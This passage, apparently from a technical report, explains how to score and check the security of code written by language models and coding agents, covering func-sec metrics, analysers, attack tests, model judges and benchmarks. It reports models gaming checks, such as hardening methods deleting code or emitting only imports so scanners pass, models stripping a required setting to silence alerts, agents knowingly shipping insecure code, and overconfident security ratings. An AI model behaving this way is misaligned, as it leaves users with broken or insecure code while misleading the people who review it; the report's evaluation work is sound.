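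A developer could not get nearly the same protection by asking the smallest model 50 times, because someone would have to pick out the secure answer, and functional tests can't do that. In the worked example, suppose a team generates three answers per task, runs functional tests and keeps the first answer that works. The archive task yields a secure program five times in eight, and the log task never does, so the average is 0.31. That is barely better than the 0.25 for accepting the first answer, and well below the func-sec@3 score of 0.46, which a team can reach only with a reliable security test. A buyer without such a test should give most weight to func-sec@1 and treat func-sec at high k as a sign of what the model might achieve with better checking.

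The gap and the conditional vulnerability rate help explain a func-sec score but can't replace it. For example, a model that writes no working code has a gap of zero. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a milder case: GLM 4.7 Flash had about the same gap at k = 1 as the larger model in its family, but only because it scored lower on both function and security.

### What happened when researchers rescored hardened models

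Researchers have developed several ways to make a model write safer code. Four of them show how much the scoring matters:

- SVEN puts a trained prefix in front of the prompt to steer the model.
- SafeCoder trains the model further on secure and insecure examples.
- CodeGuard+ changes how the software picks tokens, so that it favours secure code.
- PromSec rewrites the prompt repeatedly until a scanner finds no weakness in the result.

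Developers of such methods have mostly measured security on one set of tasks and function on another. Measured that way, SafeCoder made CodeLlama 7B's code much more secure with no loss of function. But when Peng and colleagues scored security and function on the same tasks, SafeCoder lowered the model's func@1 from 30.8% to 15.4% and its func-sec@1 from 13.8% to 7.4%. They suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive operations, which ordinary functional benchmarks rarely require.

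The gap can be misleading by itself. In the same figures, it fell from 17 points to 8, but the model also became about half as useful. The conditional vulnerability rate at k = 1 fell only from about 55% to 52%, so SafeCoder had mostly reduced the amount of working code and done little for the security of what remained.

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on Python tasks with tests for both function and security. They counted missing answers as failures, which matters because SafeCoder produced only 73.4% of the expected programs. Bandit found no weakness in 54.6% of the expected programs, and CodeQL found none in 64.8%. They counted a program as secure and working only if it passed both analysers, a GPT-4o judge and the tests, and they reported that 10.2% did.

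That last number, 10.2%, doesn't fit the rest of their results. Only 3.0% of the programs passed the tests, and a program had to pass the tests to pass all of the checks. GPT-4o alone judged 10.1% secure, which is almost the same figure, so the calculation may have left out the tests. The true figure is probably 3% or less, but even 10.2% would mean that the scanners greatly overstated how much usable, secure code SafeCoder wrote. The discrepancy was even wider for PromSec. CodeQL passed 98.5% of PromSec's programs, but 60.0% did not work and only 13.3% passed the tests. Tessa and colleagues did not run the original models on the same tasks, so their results don't show whether the methods made the models better or worse.

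*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) did make that comparison for all four methods. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, PromSec reduced the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs that worked and passed all three of the study's analysers from 32.2% to 24.5%. The share that passed Bandit rose from 75.4% to 84.7%, and the share that passed Bearer, another static analyser, rose from 64.5% to 73.3%, but the share that worked fell from 50.8% to 31.7%.

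To find out why, Dai and colleagues inspected programs from one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, that had gone from insecure but working to secure but broken. Each method had simply removed the vulnerable code in between 60% and 92% of cases. With SVEN and CodeGuard+, another 6% to 9% of cases were junk, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. One task was to create a set of files with a random number in each. The original program worked but let an attacker choose where the files went. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the import lines and the function name, which any scanner would pass.

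With the same model, the methods also broke between 28% and 70% of the programs that had been both working and secure. CodeGuard+ was a partial exception because it raised the joint score of two other models on BigCodeBench. However, Dai and colleagues had given it an advantage by listing in the prompt the types of weakness that scanners had found in the original model's code.

Dai and colleagues also argue that requiring a program to pass every functional test is too strict, because a developer can easily finish a program that lacks a few simple lines. Their alternative, SAFE@k, gives a vulnerable program zero and a secure one partial credit. If x is the share of functional tests that the program passes, the credit is:

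(eˣ − 1) / (e − 1)

SAFE@k is the average score over the k answers. A secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.38, and one that passes 80% scores 0.71. This puts nearly finished code further ahead of half-finished code than a straight percentage would.

The two ways of scoring can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a method helps. On a harder set of tasks, PromSec lowered the share of GPT-4o's programs that were secure and passed every functional test from 4.0% to 3.5%, but raised its SAFE@1 from 0.107 to 0.123. Partial credit is reasonable for a developer who will finish the code by hand. However, as the deleted-code cases show, a program can pass many of its tests and be secure only because some of its code is missing, and the developer may still have to write the difficult operation. For choosing a model, func-sec is the safer main score, with partial credit as a supplement.

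Both re-evaluations used mostly small models that are now outdated, so their results are better evidence about scoring than about how much hardening could improve a current model.

### Severity, repair and cost

None of these measures accounts for severity. A flaw that lets an attacker forge a log entry and one that lets an attacker run commands on the server each count as one failed security test. Two models could therefore have the same func-sec@1 even if one mostly produces the first kind of flaw and the other mostly produces the second. An evaluator should at least report the conditional vulnerability rate for each type of weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend the same breakdown when a vendor releases a new version, because an overall improvement can hide a weakness that the previous version had avoided.

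Program repair needs its own score, and the natural one is the share of vulnerable programs that the model makes secure without breaking them. This score depends on how much help the prompt gives. VJBench is one source of the repair tasks in LLMSecCode. Its developers told models which lines were vulnerable, but Rydén and colleagues did not, because a real user might not know. All nine models they tested did poorly on these tasks.

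An evaluator should also report how often a repair breaks working code. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had three older models repair their own programs when the models' confidence in the programs' security was low. At most 2.4% of the repair attempts succeeded. GPT-4o-mini's repairs broke 69% of its programs that had worked. The secure share of its working programs rose from 23.3% to 30.2%, but the share of all its programs that were both working and secure fell from 6.9% to 3.7%. Reporting only the first rate would make the repairs look like progress. The self-testing loop of Al Mamun and Uddin did far less damage, probably because it used newer models and discarded repairs that failed its checks.

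Strict scoring can also undervalue repairs. In another of these experiments, Siddiq and colleagues showed the models examples of secure code before asking for a fix. The models removed 61% to 65% of the vulnerabilities, but only 0.4% to 3.3% of the programs were both secure and working. Some of GPT-4o-mini's programs failed only because they left out a newline at the end of a greeting. When the two rates differ this much, an evaluator should read a sample of the failures before blaming the model.

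Models divide text into tokens differently, so an evaluator should compare their costs in money and time rather than in tokens. A useful figure is the total bill divided by the number of programs that both work and are secure. In the worked example, 20 answers produced five such programs, so each cost as much as four answers. All five were for the archive task, and none of the answers to the log task was secure. A low average cost is of little use to a buyer whose work consists mostly of tasks that the model never does securely.

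### Does a model's confidence track the security of its code?

If a model could reliably estimate whether its code is secure, developers could review the doubtful answers and spend less time on the rest. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be secure should be secure.

Siddiq and colleagues tested 36,000 programs that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote for the 100 SALLM tasks. After each program, they asked the model in a separate request for the probability that the code was secure. They then ran functional and attack tests and counted a program as secure only if it worked and the attack failed.

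Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts the N answers into ten groups by stated confidence. In each group it takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were secure, and then averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |secure shareᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for secure and 0 for insecure. Lower scores are better for both measures.

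Suppose a model rates each of ten programs as 90% likely to be secure, and five are. Its calibration error is 0.4 and its Brier score is 0.41. If it had rated all ten at 50%, its calibration error would be zero, but a developer still couldn't tell which five to review. Its Brier score would be 0.25, because that score reaches zero only if the model gives 100% to the secure programs and 0% to the others.

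All three models were overconfident. The calibration error was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and changing the temperature made little difference. Siddiq and colleagues also measured "False Trust", the share of all answers that were not secure even though the model rated them at 80% or higher. It was 34% for GPT-4o-mini, 38% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 18% for Gemini.

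GPT-4o-mini's error rate among its confident answers was higher than the figure the paper's discussion gives for it. Only about 14% of all its answers were secure. Even if it had rated its confidence in all of those at 80% or higher, about 70% of its confident answers would still have been insecure. A team that skipped review for those answers would have accepted mostly insecure code.

Part of the overconfidence arose because Siddiq and colleagues told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but scored code that failed those tests as insecure. When they removed the programs that didn't work, the calibration error fell by 31–39%, to about 0.15 for Gemini and 0.29 for the other two models. These lower figures are a fairer measure of how well the models could judge security, and they still show considerable error, but the filter removed between 46% and 86% of the programs.

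Other ways of estimating confidence also have problems. Using the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens gave a calibration error of about 0.8, since a model can assign high probabilities to insecure code. Generating 20 answers and using the share that passed the tests gave an error near zero, but only because the researchers calculated the confidence from the test results. This method also gives every answer to a task the same rating, so it can't help a developer choose among them.

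Calibration was also poor on larger projects. When the models tried to fix real vulnerabilities in existing repositories, False Trust was between 70% and 83%, partly because patches that did not build counted as insecure. An evaluator can still record a model's stated confidence, since it may help reviewers decide which programs to read first. But stated confidence should not raise the model's security score, and code rated with high confidence still needs to be tested.

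## How can an evaluator tell whether generated code is secure?

A score such as func-sec@k is only as reliable as the check that decides which programs are secure. This check, which software testers call an oracle, can be a static analyser, an attack on the running program, a human reviewer, another language model or a mathematical proof. Any of these can be wrong, either by marking a secure program as insecure (a false alarm) or by passing an insecure one (a miss). Researchers usually report precision, the share of flagged programs that are insecure, and recall, the share of insecure programs that the oracle flags. To measure either, they need a second oracle to supply the right answers, and it can also be wrong.

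### How static analysers read code

Bandit first turns a Python program into a syntax tree, in which every function, call and argument is a node. It then walks through the tree and runs a set of small checks on the nodes. Take this line:

```python
subprocess.run("ping " + host, shell=True)
```

The tree contains a call to `subprocess.run` with `shell` set to true. One of Bandit's checks flags that combination because that setting passes the text to a command shell, where a "host name" such as `example.com; whoami` would run a second command. Bandit raises the alert even if the program has already checked `host` against a list of approved names. Semgrep, another common analyser, also matches code patterns, using rules that resemble the code they match.

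CodeQL stores facts about the program in a database, such as which function calls which and where each value goes. A security rule is a query on that database. For injection flaws, the query uses a list of sources, where outside data enters, and a list of sinks, where that data can do harm. It searches for any path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a recognised cleaning step. CodeQL can therefore follow a host name from a web request through several functions to the shell, but it produces no alert for a source or sink that isn't on the lists.

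This kind of query could miss the log function, because `msg` is a parameter and nothing in those lines shows that an outsider controls it. A complete web application would include the path from the request to the log, so CodeQL may do worse on single-function test tasks than on real projects.

A missing safeguard is harder to detect than a dangerous function call. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that hashes passwords with SHA-256 but adds no salt, the random value that makes two identical passwords produce different hashes. The code contains no forbidden function, since SHA-256 is fine for many other purposes. Likewise, a function that deletes an account without checking who asked looks the same as one whose caller has already checked. To flag either problem, an analyser would need a rule about what the code should contain, which depends on the task.

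### How often static analysers are wrong

A well-known study, *SecurityEval Dataset* (Siddiq and Santos, 2022), gave a now long-outdated version of Copilot 130 Python prompts, each built around one weakness. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 24 of the resulting programs (18.46%) and Bandit in 14 (10.77%), while manual review found it in 96 (73.84%). Even if every CodeQL alert was correct, CodeQL caught only a quarter of the cases that manual review found. An alert counted only if it named the same CWE type as the prompt, which may have lowered CodeQL's count. However, 36 of the prompts came from examples in CodeQL's own documentation, which may have raised it.

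*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) reported a much better result for the Insecure Code Detector, the analyser used in CyberSecEval's Instruct test. Its 189 rules cover 50 CWE types in eight languages. Against hand labels for 50 model answers per language, it had 96% precision and 79% recall. But Bhatt and colleagues had also created the test prompts from open-source code that the detector flagged, so the models' answers tended to involve the patterns its rules describe. Its recall could be much lower on other code.

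Some of those prompts practically required the flagged answer. *Rethinking CyberSecEval* (Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, 2024) cites one that asks for a C function using `rand()`, which the detector flags. The paper found explicit references to insecure practices in 23.5% of the Instruct prompts, and removing them raised the models' scores by 8.3–13.1%.

CyberSecEval's measure of code quality has a related flaw. It compares the text of an answer with the original code that the detector flagged, so a model that reproduces the insecure line scores higher on quality and lower on security. Bhatt and colleagues found that models with higher quality scores wrote more insecure code, but their measure would tend to produce that pattern by itself.

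In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on working programs from three models. On a set of tasks called RiskyPy, 47.6–61.2% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5–58.0% of all working programs, so a flag was little help in identifying insecure code. These figures apply only to RiskyPy, where a language model was used to classify programs as secure or insecure.

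DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote 211 working programs over three runs, and the analysers flagged about 189 of them. About 90 of the flagged programs were insecure and 99 were secure. Of the 22 programs without a flag, six were insecure. Flagged programs were more likely to be insecure than unflagged ones (48% against 27%), but the analysers also flagged 86% of the secure programs.

The share of insecure code that analysers catch varies enormously between studies:

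| Tasks | Analysers | Reference oracle | Insecure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | Bandit, Semgrep | Model judge | 80–94% |
| CyberSecEval | Insecure Code Detector | Hand labels | 79% |
| BaxBench | Bandit, Semgrep | Attacks on a running server | 32–42% |
| SecurityEval | CodeQL | Hand labels | At most 25% |
| Rahman and colleagues' 899 tasks | Bandit, Semgrep and two others | Security tests | 15% |
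| SecEvalPlus | Bandit, Semgrep | Security tests | 4–6% |

The BaxBench row leaves out one model that produced only 12 working programs. The two highest figures come from the two sets whose developers used static analysers to choose tasks. RiskyPy's developers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to it. On the other sets, the analysers missed most of the insecure code. Rahman and colleagues also found that, on their 899 tasks, the analysers flagged 12% of the secure programs and almost the same share of the insecure ones.

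A buyer might accept a high error rate if it affected every model equally. Siddiq and Santos suggested that automatic checks could still be handy for a quick comparison of two tools, and in their test Copilot looked slightly worse than its rival, InCoder, whether CodeQL, Bandit or a person did the checking. But models differ in the flaws they tend to write. Suppose two models each produce 100 working programs, and an analyser catches 80% of dangerous calls, 10% of missing checks and raises no false alarms (the numbers are invented):

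| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with a dangerous call | 20 | 5 |
| Programs with a missing check | 10 | 40 |
| Actually secure | 70 | 55 |
| Flagged by the analyser | 16 + 1 = 17 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Secure according to the analyser | 83 | 92 |

Model A is 15 points safer than Model B, but the analyser rates Model B as nine points safer. Running more tasks wouldn't correct this error, because it depends on the kind of flaw rather than on chance.

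False alarms can also reverse a ranking, as they apparently did in Lunghi and colleagues' results. The analysers flagged 90% of DeepSeek's working RiskyPy programs and 75–77% of those from two Qwen2.5 models. By that measure DeepSeek would be the least secure of the three, but according to the model judge it was the most secure.

The distortion grows if the model has already received the analyser's alerts. Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of passing alerts to a model while it writes or revises code. They tried each with three models, and the share of RiskyPy programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. According to the judge, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two. An evaluator should therefore never score an agent with the same analyser that the agent runs.

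Despite these problems, some current research still uses CodeQL as its main measure of security. For example, *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards duplicate answers and code that doesn't compile, then reports the share of remaining answers that CodeQL passes. Discarding duplicates can distort this score. If a model gives the same insecure answer 20 times and five different secure answers once each, it scores five out of six, or 83%, although a developer would get secure code only 20% of the time.

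### Attacking the running program

A dynamic security test runs the code on an attack input and observes whether the attack works. CWEval relies on such tests. For each task, the model receives the opening of a source file, which lists the libraries it may use and gives a function's name, its parameters and a comment on what it should do. The comment calls for a security-sensitive operation but doesn't mention security. CWEval's log-injection task uses the same two checks as the earlier `record` example. Its functional oracle logs an ordinary message, and its security oracle logs one with a forged entry.

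Each task also has two reference solutions for checking the oracles. Like the two versions of `record`, one passes only the functional oracle and the other also passes the security oracle. If the insecure solution passed both, the attack would be too weak, and if the secure solution failed the functional oracle, the task would penalise safe code. Santos de Moura and colleagues still had to make three minor fixes to CWEval's tests.

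Failing an attack test is strong evidence that code is insecure, because someone can watch the attack succeed, but passing shows only that one attack did not work. The repaired `record` removes the two usual line-break characters, but Unicode has others, and a Python script that divides the log with `splitlines()` would treat them as line breaks. An attacker could use one of these characters, which the test never tried, to forge an entry. The function also writes `time` to the log without cleaning it, which is safe only if outsiders can't control that value.

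Tests of cryptography have the same limit. For password hashing, Rahman and colleagues require two hashes of the same password to differ. This is a sensible design because it checks a visible effect of salting and accepts any library that produces it. But SHA-256 with a random salt would pass, even though it is a poor choice for passwords because an attacker who steals the hashes can try guesses very quickly.

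Attack tests can also fail good code. Rahman and colleagues used some tasks that concern CWE-770, the failure to limit how much of a resource a user can consume. In 98% of these tasks, the test enforces a limit that the prompt never mentions. A developer could reasonably consider a program correct without that limit, and a model that passes may have guessed what the tester intended.

An attack can also fail because the application is broken. In BaxBench, models write complete web applications, and the test attacks the running server, which must accept connections from outside its container. Semgrep has a rule against accepting such connections. When Lunghi and colleagues passed Semgrep's alerts to the models, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. With one of the methods, successful attacks on DeepSeek's applications fell from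 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share of applications that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. Many servers had become unreachable for both users and attackers. The share of applications that were both working and secure, which is the figure a buyer needs, fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

One hand-written attack is often not enough to reveal a memory error, because a C program that reads past the end of a buffer may return harmless data and keep running. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) describes two techniques that help. A fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, and a sanitiser adds checks to the program so that it reports an invalid memory access when one happens. However, sanitisers slow programs down considerably, and fuzzers can miss flaws that only a very specific input triggers.

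Most of the work in dynamic testing is writing the tests, because someone who understands the weakness has to write one for each task. Once the tests exist, running them on another model takes little effort. *SeCodePLT* (2024) argues that analysers and model judges are less precise than dynamic tests, and it reduces the work of writing tests by generating variations of hand-checked examples. Its dataset has more than 5,900 samples in Python, Java, C and C++.

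### Human reviewers

People are the best judges of missing permissions and other flaws in a program's logic because they can consider what the program is for. But they are slow, and they disagree. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to label the same 50 RiskyPy programs. Both counted a program as secure if it had no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. They agreed on 33 programs. One engineer called 30 programs secure and the other 17, so a model's score would have been 60% or 34% depending on who reviewed its code.

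Some agreement happens by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the engineers had labelled at random but kept their own rates of "secure", they would have agreed on 0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66 = 46.8% of the programs. They actually agreed on 66%, so κ is (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The same engineer was stricter in 15 of their 17 disagreements, so they probably differed mostly on how serious a risk must be to make a program insecure. A written threshold with worked examples might have removed part of the difference.

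This result also makes the SecurityEval figure less certain. Siddiq and Santos looked for one named weakness in each program, which is easier than judging whether the code is secure overall, but another pair of readers might not have arrived at exactly 96.

Professional penetration testers, who simulate real attacks, can find complicated vulnerabilities that no single rule describes. Hermann and colleagues note that this work is expensive, that its results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and that testers may overlook simple flaws that an automatic tool would catch every time.

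### Model judges

A language model can review code in any programming language and explain possible flaws. Lunghi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as their RiskyPy judge and compared its answers on 50 programs with those of the two engineers. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, while the engineers agreed with each other on 33 programs, or 66%. The judge gave the same answer as both engineers on 28 of those 33, or about 85%, but these were probably the easier cases, and 50 programs is a small sample.

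Rahman and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They had it name the vulnerable lines in 5,276 programs and compared its verdicts with security tests. At a false-alarm rate of 12%, the same as the static analysers', it flagged 21% of the working but insecure programs, compared with their 18%. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with RiskyPy. RiskyPy's programs tend to contain a visibly risky call, whereas many of the flaws in Rahman and colleagues' programs were missing checks. Some tests also enforced limits that were missing from the prompt, so some of the model's "misses" may be faults in the tests.

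How an evaluator questions the judge also matters. In the same study, the researchers measured how often each method picked a secure program when a model had written both secure and insecure working programs for a task. Random choice succeeded 53% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 68%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much older open-weight model, reached 75% when the researchers asked it whether the code had a vulnerability and used the probability it gave to "yes". GPT-5.6 Sol had only listed suspicious lines, without a graded score to separate close cases.

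Rahman and colleagues' own method, called audit pressure, reached 77%, though on 120 cases its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. It shows a model the finished program twice, once with instructions to review its security and once to review its style. For each token of the program, it measures how willing the model is to repeat that token in its revised version:

audit pressure = log p(token | style review) − log p(token | security review)

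In one example, a program passed a user's expression to Python's `eval`, which executes it as code. The style reviewer gave the text that followed `eval` a 51% probability, while the security reviewer gave it less than 1% and a safer alternative a higher probability. The pressure there is therefore above 3.9. If a check is missing, the pressure appears on the line where the security reviewer would have inserted it, a location that no pattern-matching rule can identify. Scores are comparable only between answers to the same task, so a team can use them to decide which program to keep or read first, but not to estimate what share of a model's code is insecure.

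Using GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge cost $7.30 per 1,000 programs, which is cheap compared with human review. But a judge can also favour code from related models, and comments in the code can mislead it. For example, the comment "prevent path traversal" may appear above code that does not prevent it. Rahman and colleagues removed all comments before their auditing model read the programs, and evaluators who use judges should do the same.

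### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input the property covers, whereas a test checks only some inputs. The evaluator states the property mathematically, and a tool searches for a proof or for an input that violates the property. For the log function, the property might be that no value of `msg` can add more than one line to the file. The repaired version satisfies this if "line" means text that ends in one of the two usual line-break characters. The proof would not cover the Unicode characters or `time`, because the property leaves them out.

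According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, Tihanyi and colleagues used formal verification to check 331,000 C programs generated by nine models and found at least 62.07% of them vulnerable, with only minor differences between the models. Formal verification suits memory errors and arithmetic overflow in C because the same properties apply to every program. Rules about which users may see a particular invoice depend on the application, so someone would have to write those properties by hand.

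A proof may also hold only within set bounds. Suppose a tool proves that a C program cannot crash with a memory error on any input of up to 1,000 bytes. Testing a sample of those inputs could not establish this. But the proof doesn't cover longer inputs or flaws unrelated to memory, such as one that lets an attacker forge a log entry.

Formal verification is also difficult to use for comparing models because the tool may find neither a proof nor a counterexample, leaving the evaluator unsure whether the code is insecure or just hard to verify. Counting such programs as failures would penalise a model for writing complicated code, so the evaluator should report them separately.

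### Which oracle suits which weakness?

Static rules work best when one recognisable call makes the code unsafe. Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected programs written for CWEval's Python tasks on loading YAML, a text format for data. They found that every program that used the library's unsafe loader was insecure and every one that called `yaml.safe_load` was secure, so a rule that looks for the unsafe loader would have been right each time. For most other weaknesses, an evaluator needs to run the code or have someone read it.

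| Weakness | Main oracle | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loader or other dangerous call | Static rule | Attack test, if the task may require the call |
| Log, SQL or command injection | Attack test with several inputs | CodeQL on the complete project |
| Out-of-bounds read, integer overflow | Fuzzing with a sanitiser | Formal proof for small, critical code |
| Weak password hashing | Human review | Test that equal passwords get different hashes |
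| Missing permission check | Attack test as the wrong user | Human review of who should have access |

Combining oracles helps most when they make different mistakes. Bandit and Semgrep share rules for several common patterns, and their flag rates on RiskyPy rose and fell together, so running both adds little. Rahman and colleagues gained more by combining static analysers with audit pressure. With false alarms held at 12%, static analysers alone flagged 18% of the insecure programs, audit pressure alone flagged 32%, and the two together flagged 37%.

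An evaluator should base the main score on functional and attack tests, and use analysers and a model judge to select passing programs for a person to review. If every program flagged by any oracle failed, the false alarms would add up, and a model whose safe code happens to resemble a risky pattern would be penalised most. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the programs that nothing flagged. If five of 50 are insecure, then roughly 10% of all the unflagged programs probably are too. The evaluator should draw a separate sample for each model, since an oracle may miss 5% of one model's flaws and half of another's.

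## Which programming tasks should the models be given?

An evaluator interested in log injection could show a model both versions of the `record` function and ask it to choose one. The evaluator could also have the model write the function, repair the insecure version, build a web service that keeps a log, or add logging to an existing project. A model may do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, so readers need to know the task to interpret a score.

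### Choosing between two versions

*TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models choose between a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The pairs come from MegaVul, which contains about 17,000 vulnerable C, C++ and Java functions, each stored as it was before and after the fix for a CVE. In one pair, from the networking software MiniUPnP, the repaired function differs only in checking that a memory address isn't empty before copying from it. The model answers A or B, and its score is the share of pairs for which it picks the repaired version.

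Each model judged 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java, first with a prompt that asked only which version it preferred and then with one that asked for the more secure version. Mistral Large 2512 had the lowest score, 0.48, on C and C++ when the prompt didn't mention security, and Kimi K2.5 had the highest, 0.89, on the same languages when it did. Mistral's score is about what guessing would produce, but a model that always answered A would also score about 0.5, because the researchers randomised the order of the versions. The two models marketed for coding, Codestral 2508 and Qwen3 Coder Next, were among the bottom four when the prompt didn't mention security.

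This form of test takes little effort to run because nobody has to extract code or carry out an attack. The evaluator can also add new pairs as projects fix new vulnerabilities. Damie and colleagues argue that recognising secure code is a minimum requirement for writing it, so a model that fails to recognise secure code is unlikely to write it.

Even if that is right, a high score doesn't show that a model writes secure code. The pair shows the model the flaw, whereas a developer's request gives no such clue. The repaired version also often contains an extra check, so a model that just prefers cautious-looking code would score well. A model may also recognise a risk without acting on it. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, recreated 70 situations in which AI agents had introduced vulnerabilities into real applications. The agents repeated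 the mistake in 434 of 1,680 runs, and in 90 of those 434 the agent acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. Choosing between versions could help an evaluator drop weak candidates from a long list, but the final decision needs tests of code that the models wrote.

### Writing or repairing a function

Completing a single function, as in CWEval, is the simplest test of writing code. Every model starts from the same text, and the reference solutions average about ten lines, so an evaluator can run many attempts per task. The drawback is that whoever wrote the task has already made most of the design decisions, so the model doesn't have to work out, for example, who may call the function or whether the data comes from an outsider.

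To test repair, Rydén and colleagues used two sets of real Java vulnerabilities, Vul4J with 79 and VJBench with 42. Each vulnerability comes with tests that check whether it is still there. Only 46 of the 121 were usable by 2024, because some could no longer be reproduced and others lacked documentation. Rydén and colleagues gave the models each one in its original form and in a disguised form with renamed and restructured code, so that a model couldn't rely on remembering the published fix. The resulting 92 samples cover only 46 different vulnerabilities.

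A repair task shows whether a model can find a flaw, remove it and produce code that compiles with the project's libraries, but not whether the model would have avoided the flaw when writing the code itself. The prompt used by Rydén and colleagues also revealed that something was wrong, because it asked the model to "remove any bug or vulnerability". An evaluator could mix in secure functions and count how often the model breaks them. Repair deserves the most weight at an organisation that wants to clean up old code.

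### Building a backend

A backend is the part of a web application that runs on the server, answers requests and stores data. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) combines each of 28 backend scenarios with each of 14 frameworks, such as Django and Express, which are ready-made foundations for web software. This gives 392 tasks in six programming languages. The paper gives three reasons for choosing backends: most web and cloud software depends on them, they need several functions and files to work together, and strangers can send them requests.

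The model writes the whole application. Functional tests then send the application ordinary requests, and security tests run expert-designed attacks against it. Since the tests communicate with a running server, they don't depend on how the model organised its code.

On average, about half of the correct solutions were insecure, according to the *BaxBench* project page. The models in the 2025 paper are now outdated, but in a 2026 experiment by Lunghi and colleagues, about 41% of the working BaxBench applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote without analyser alerts were still insecure.

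The 392 tasks are less varied than they might seem, because each scenario is repeated in 14 frameworks. A model that misunderstands a scenario can fail all 14 versions for the same reason. Every task also starts from scratch, whereas most professional developers spend their time changing existing software.

### Changing a real repository

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 105 functions from 30 Java projects. The model writes one function from a description that doesn't mention the security flaw, and the project's own tests check whether the function works. The model can't explore the project as an agent could, although some prompts include code retrieved from it.

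The five models tested, all now outdated, rarely wrote working code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, passing the functional tests on 16.2% of first attempts, and no model produced code that was both working and secure on more than 6%. That is about six tasks, too few to compare the models' security. CodeQL selected the tasks and also scans the answers for flaws, after which a panel of language models dismisses false alarms. The panel raised the precision of the alerts from 44.9% to 81.7%, but it reviews only those alerts, so the security check still misses any flaw that CodeQL misses.

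Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, test agents instead. "Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants and accepting an agent's code with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 requests for new features in open-source Python projects. They built each task as follows:

1. Find a saved change that fixed a known vulnerability and added tests for it, and go back to the version just before the fix.
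2. Have an agent delete the vulnerable feature, and have a second agent write a request for it that doesn't mention security.
3. Have a third agent check that the request covers every line of the repaired feature. If it doesn't, delete a larger part and write a new request.
4. Run the tests on three versions. The one without the feature must fail both the functional and the security tests, the vulnerable one must fail only the security tests, and the repaired one must pass everything.
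5. Have people read the security tests and rewrite any that would reject a different but equally secure solution.

The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and a reference solution averages 175 lines in about two files. One task is to write the Django function that checks a user's password. Claude Sonnet 4's version worked, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker could learn which usernames exist by measuring the difference in response time.

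Zhao and colleagues tried four models in three harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent had the highest score on this combined measure, at 12.9%.

Zhao and colleagues included only features that a human developer had first written insecurely, so the original developers would have scored zero. These low scores therefore don't show that agents write less secure code than people, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents' code is insecure in general. The tasks are still useful for comparing agents, because each one contains a mistake that somebody really made.

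### Testing the model or the agent

Single-function tasks test the model alone, since every model receives the same prompt and answers in one step. In repository tasks, the harness also affects the result, so the score reflects the model and harness together.

The newest SusVibes standings come from Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents and so has an interest in showing that agents need one. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists 21 pairs of harness and model, tested between February and May 2026 on an older version of the task set. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* argues for testing commercial agents, despite the expense, because professional teams use them. The table shows the five models that the company ran in two commercial harnesses. The last column in each group gives the share of tasks where the code both worked and was secure.

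| Model | Cursor: working | Cursor: both | Other harness | Other: working | Other: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | Claude Code | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 18.4% | Claude Code | 76.5% | 16.8% |
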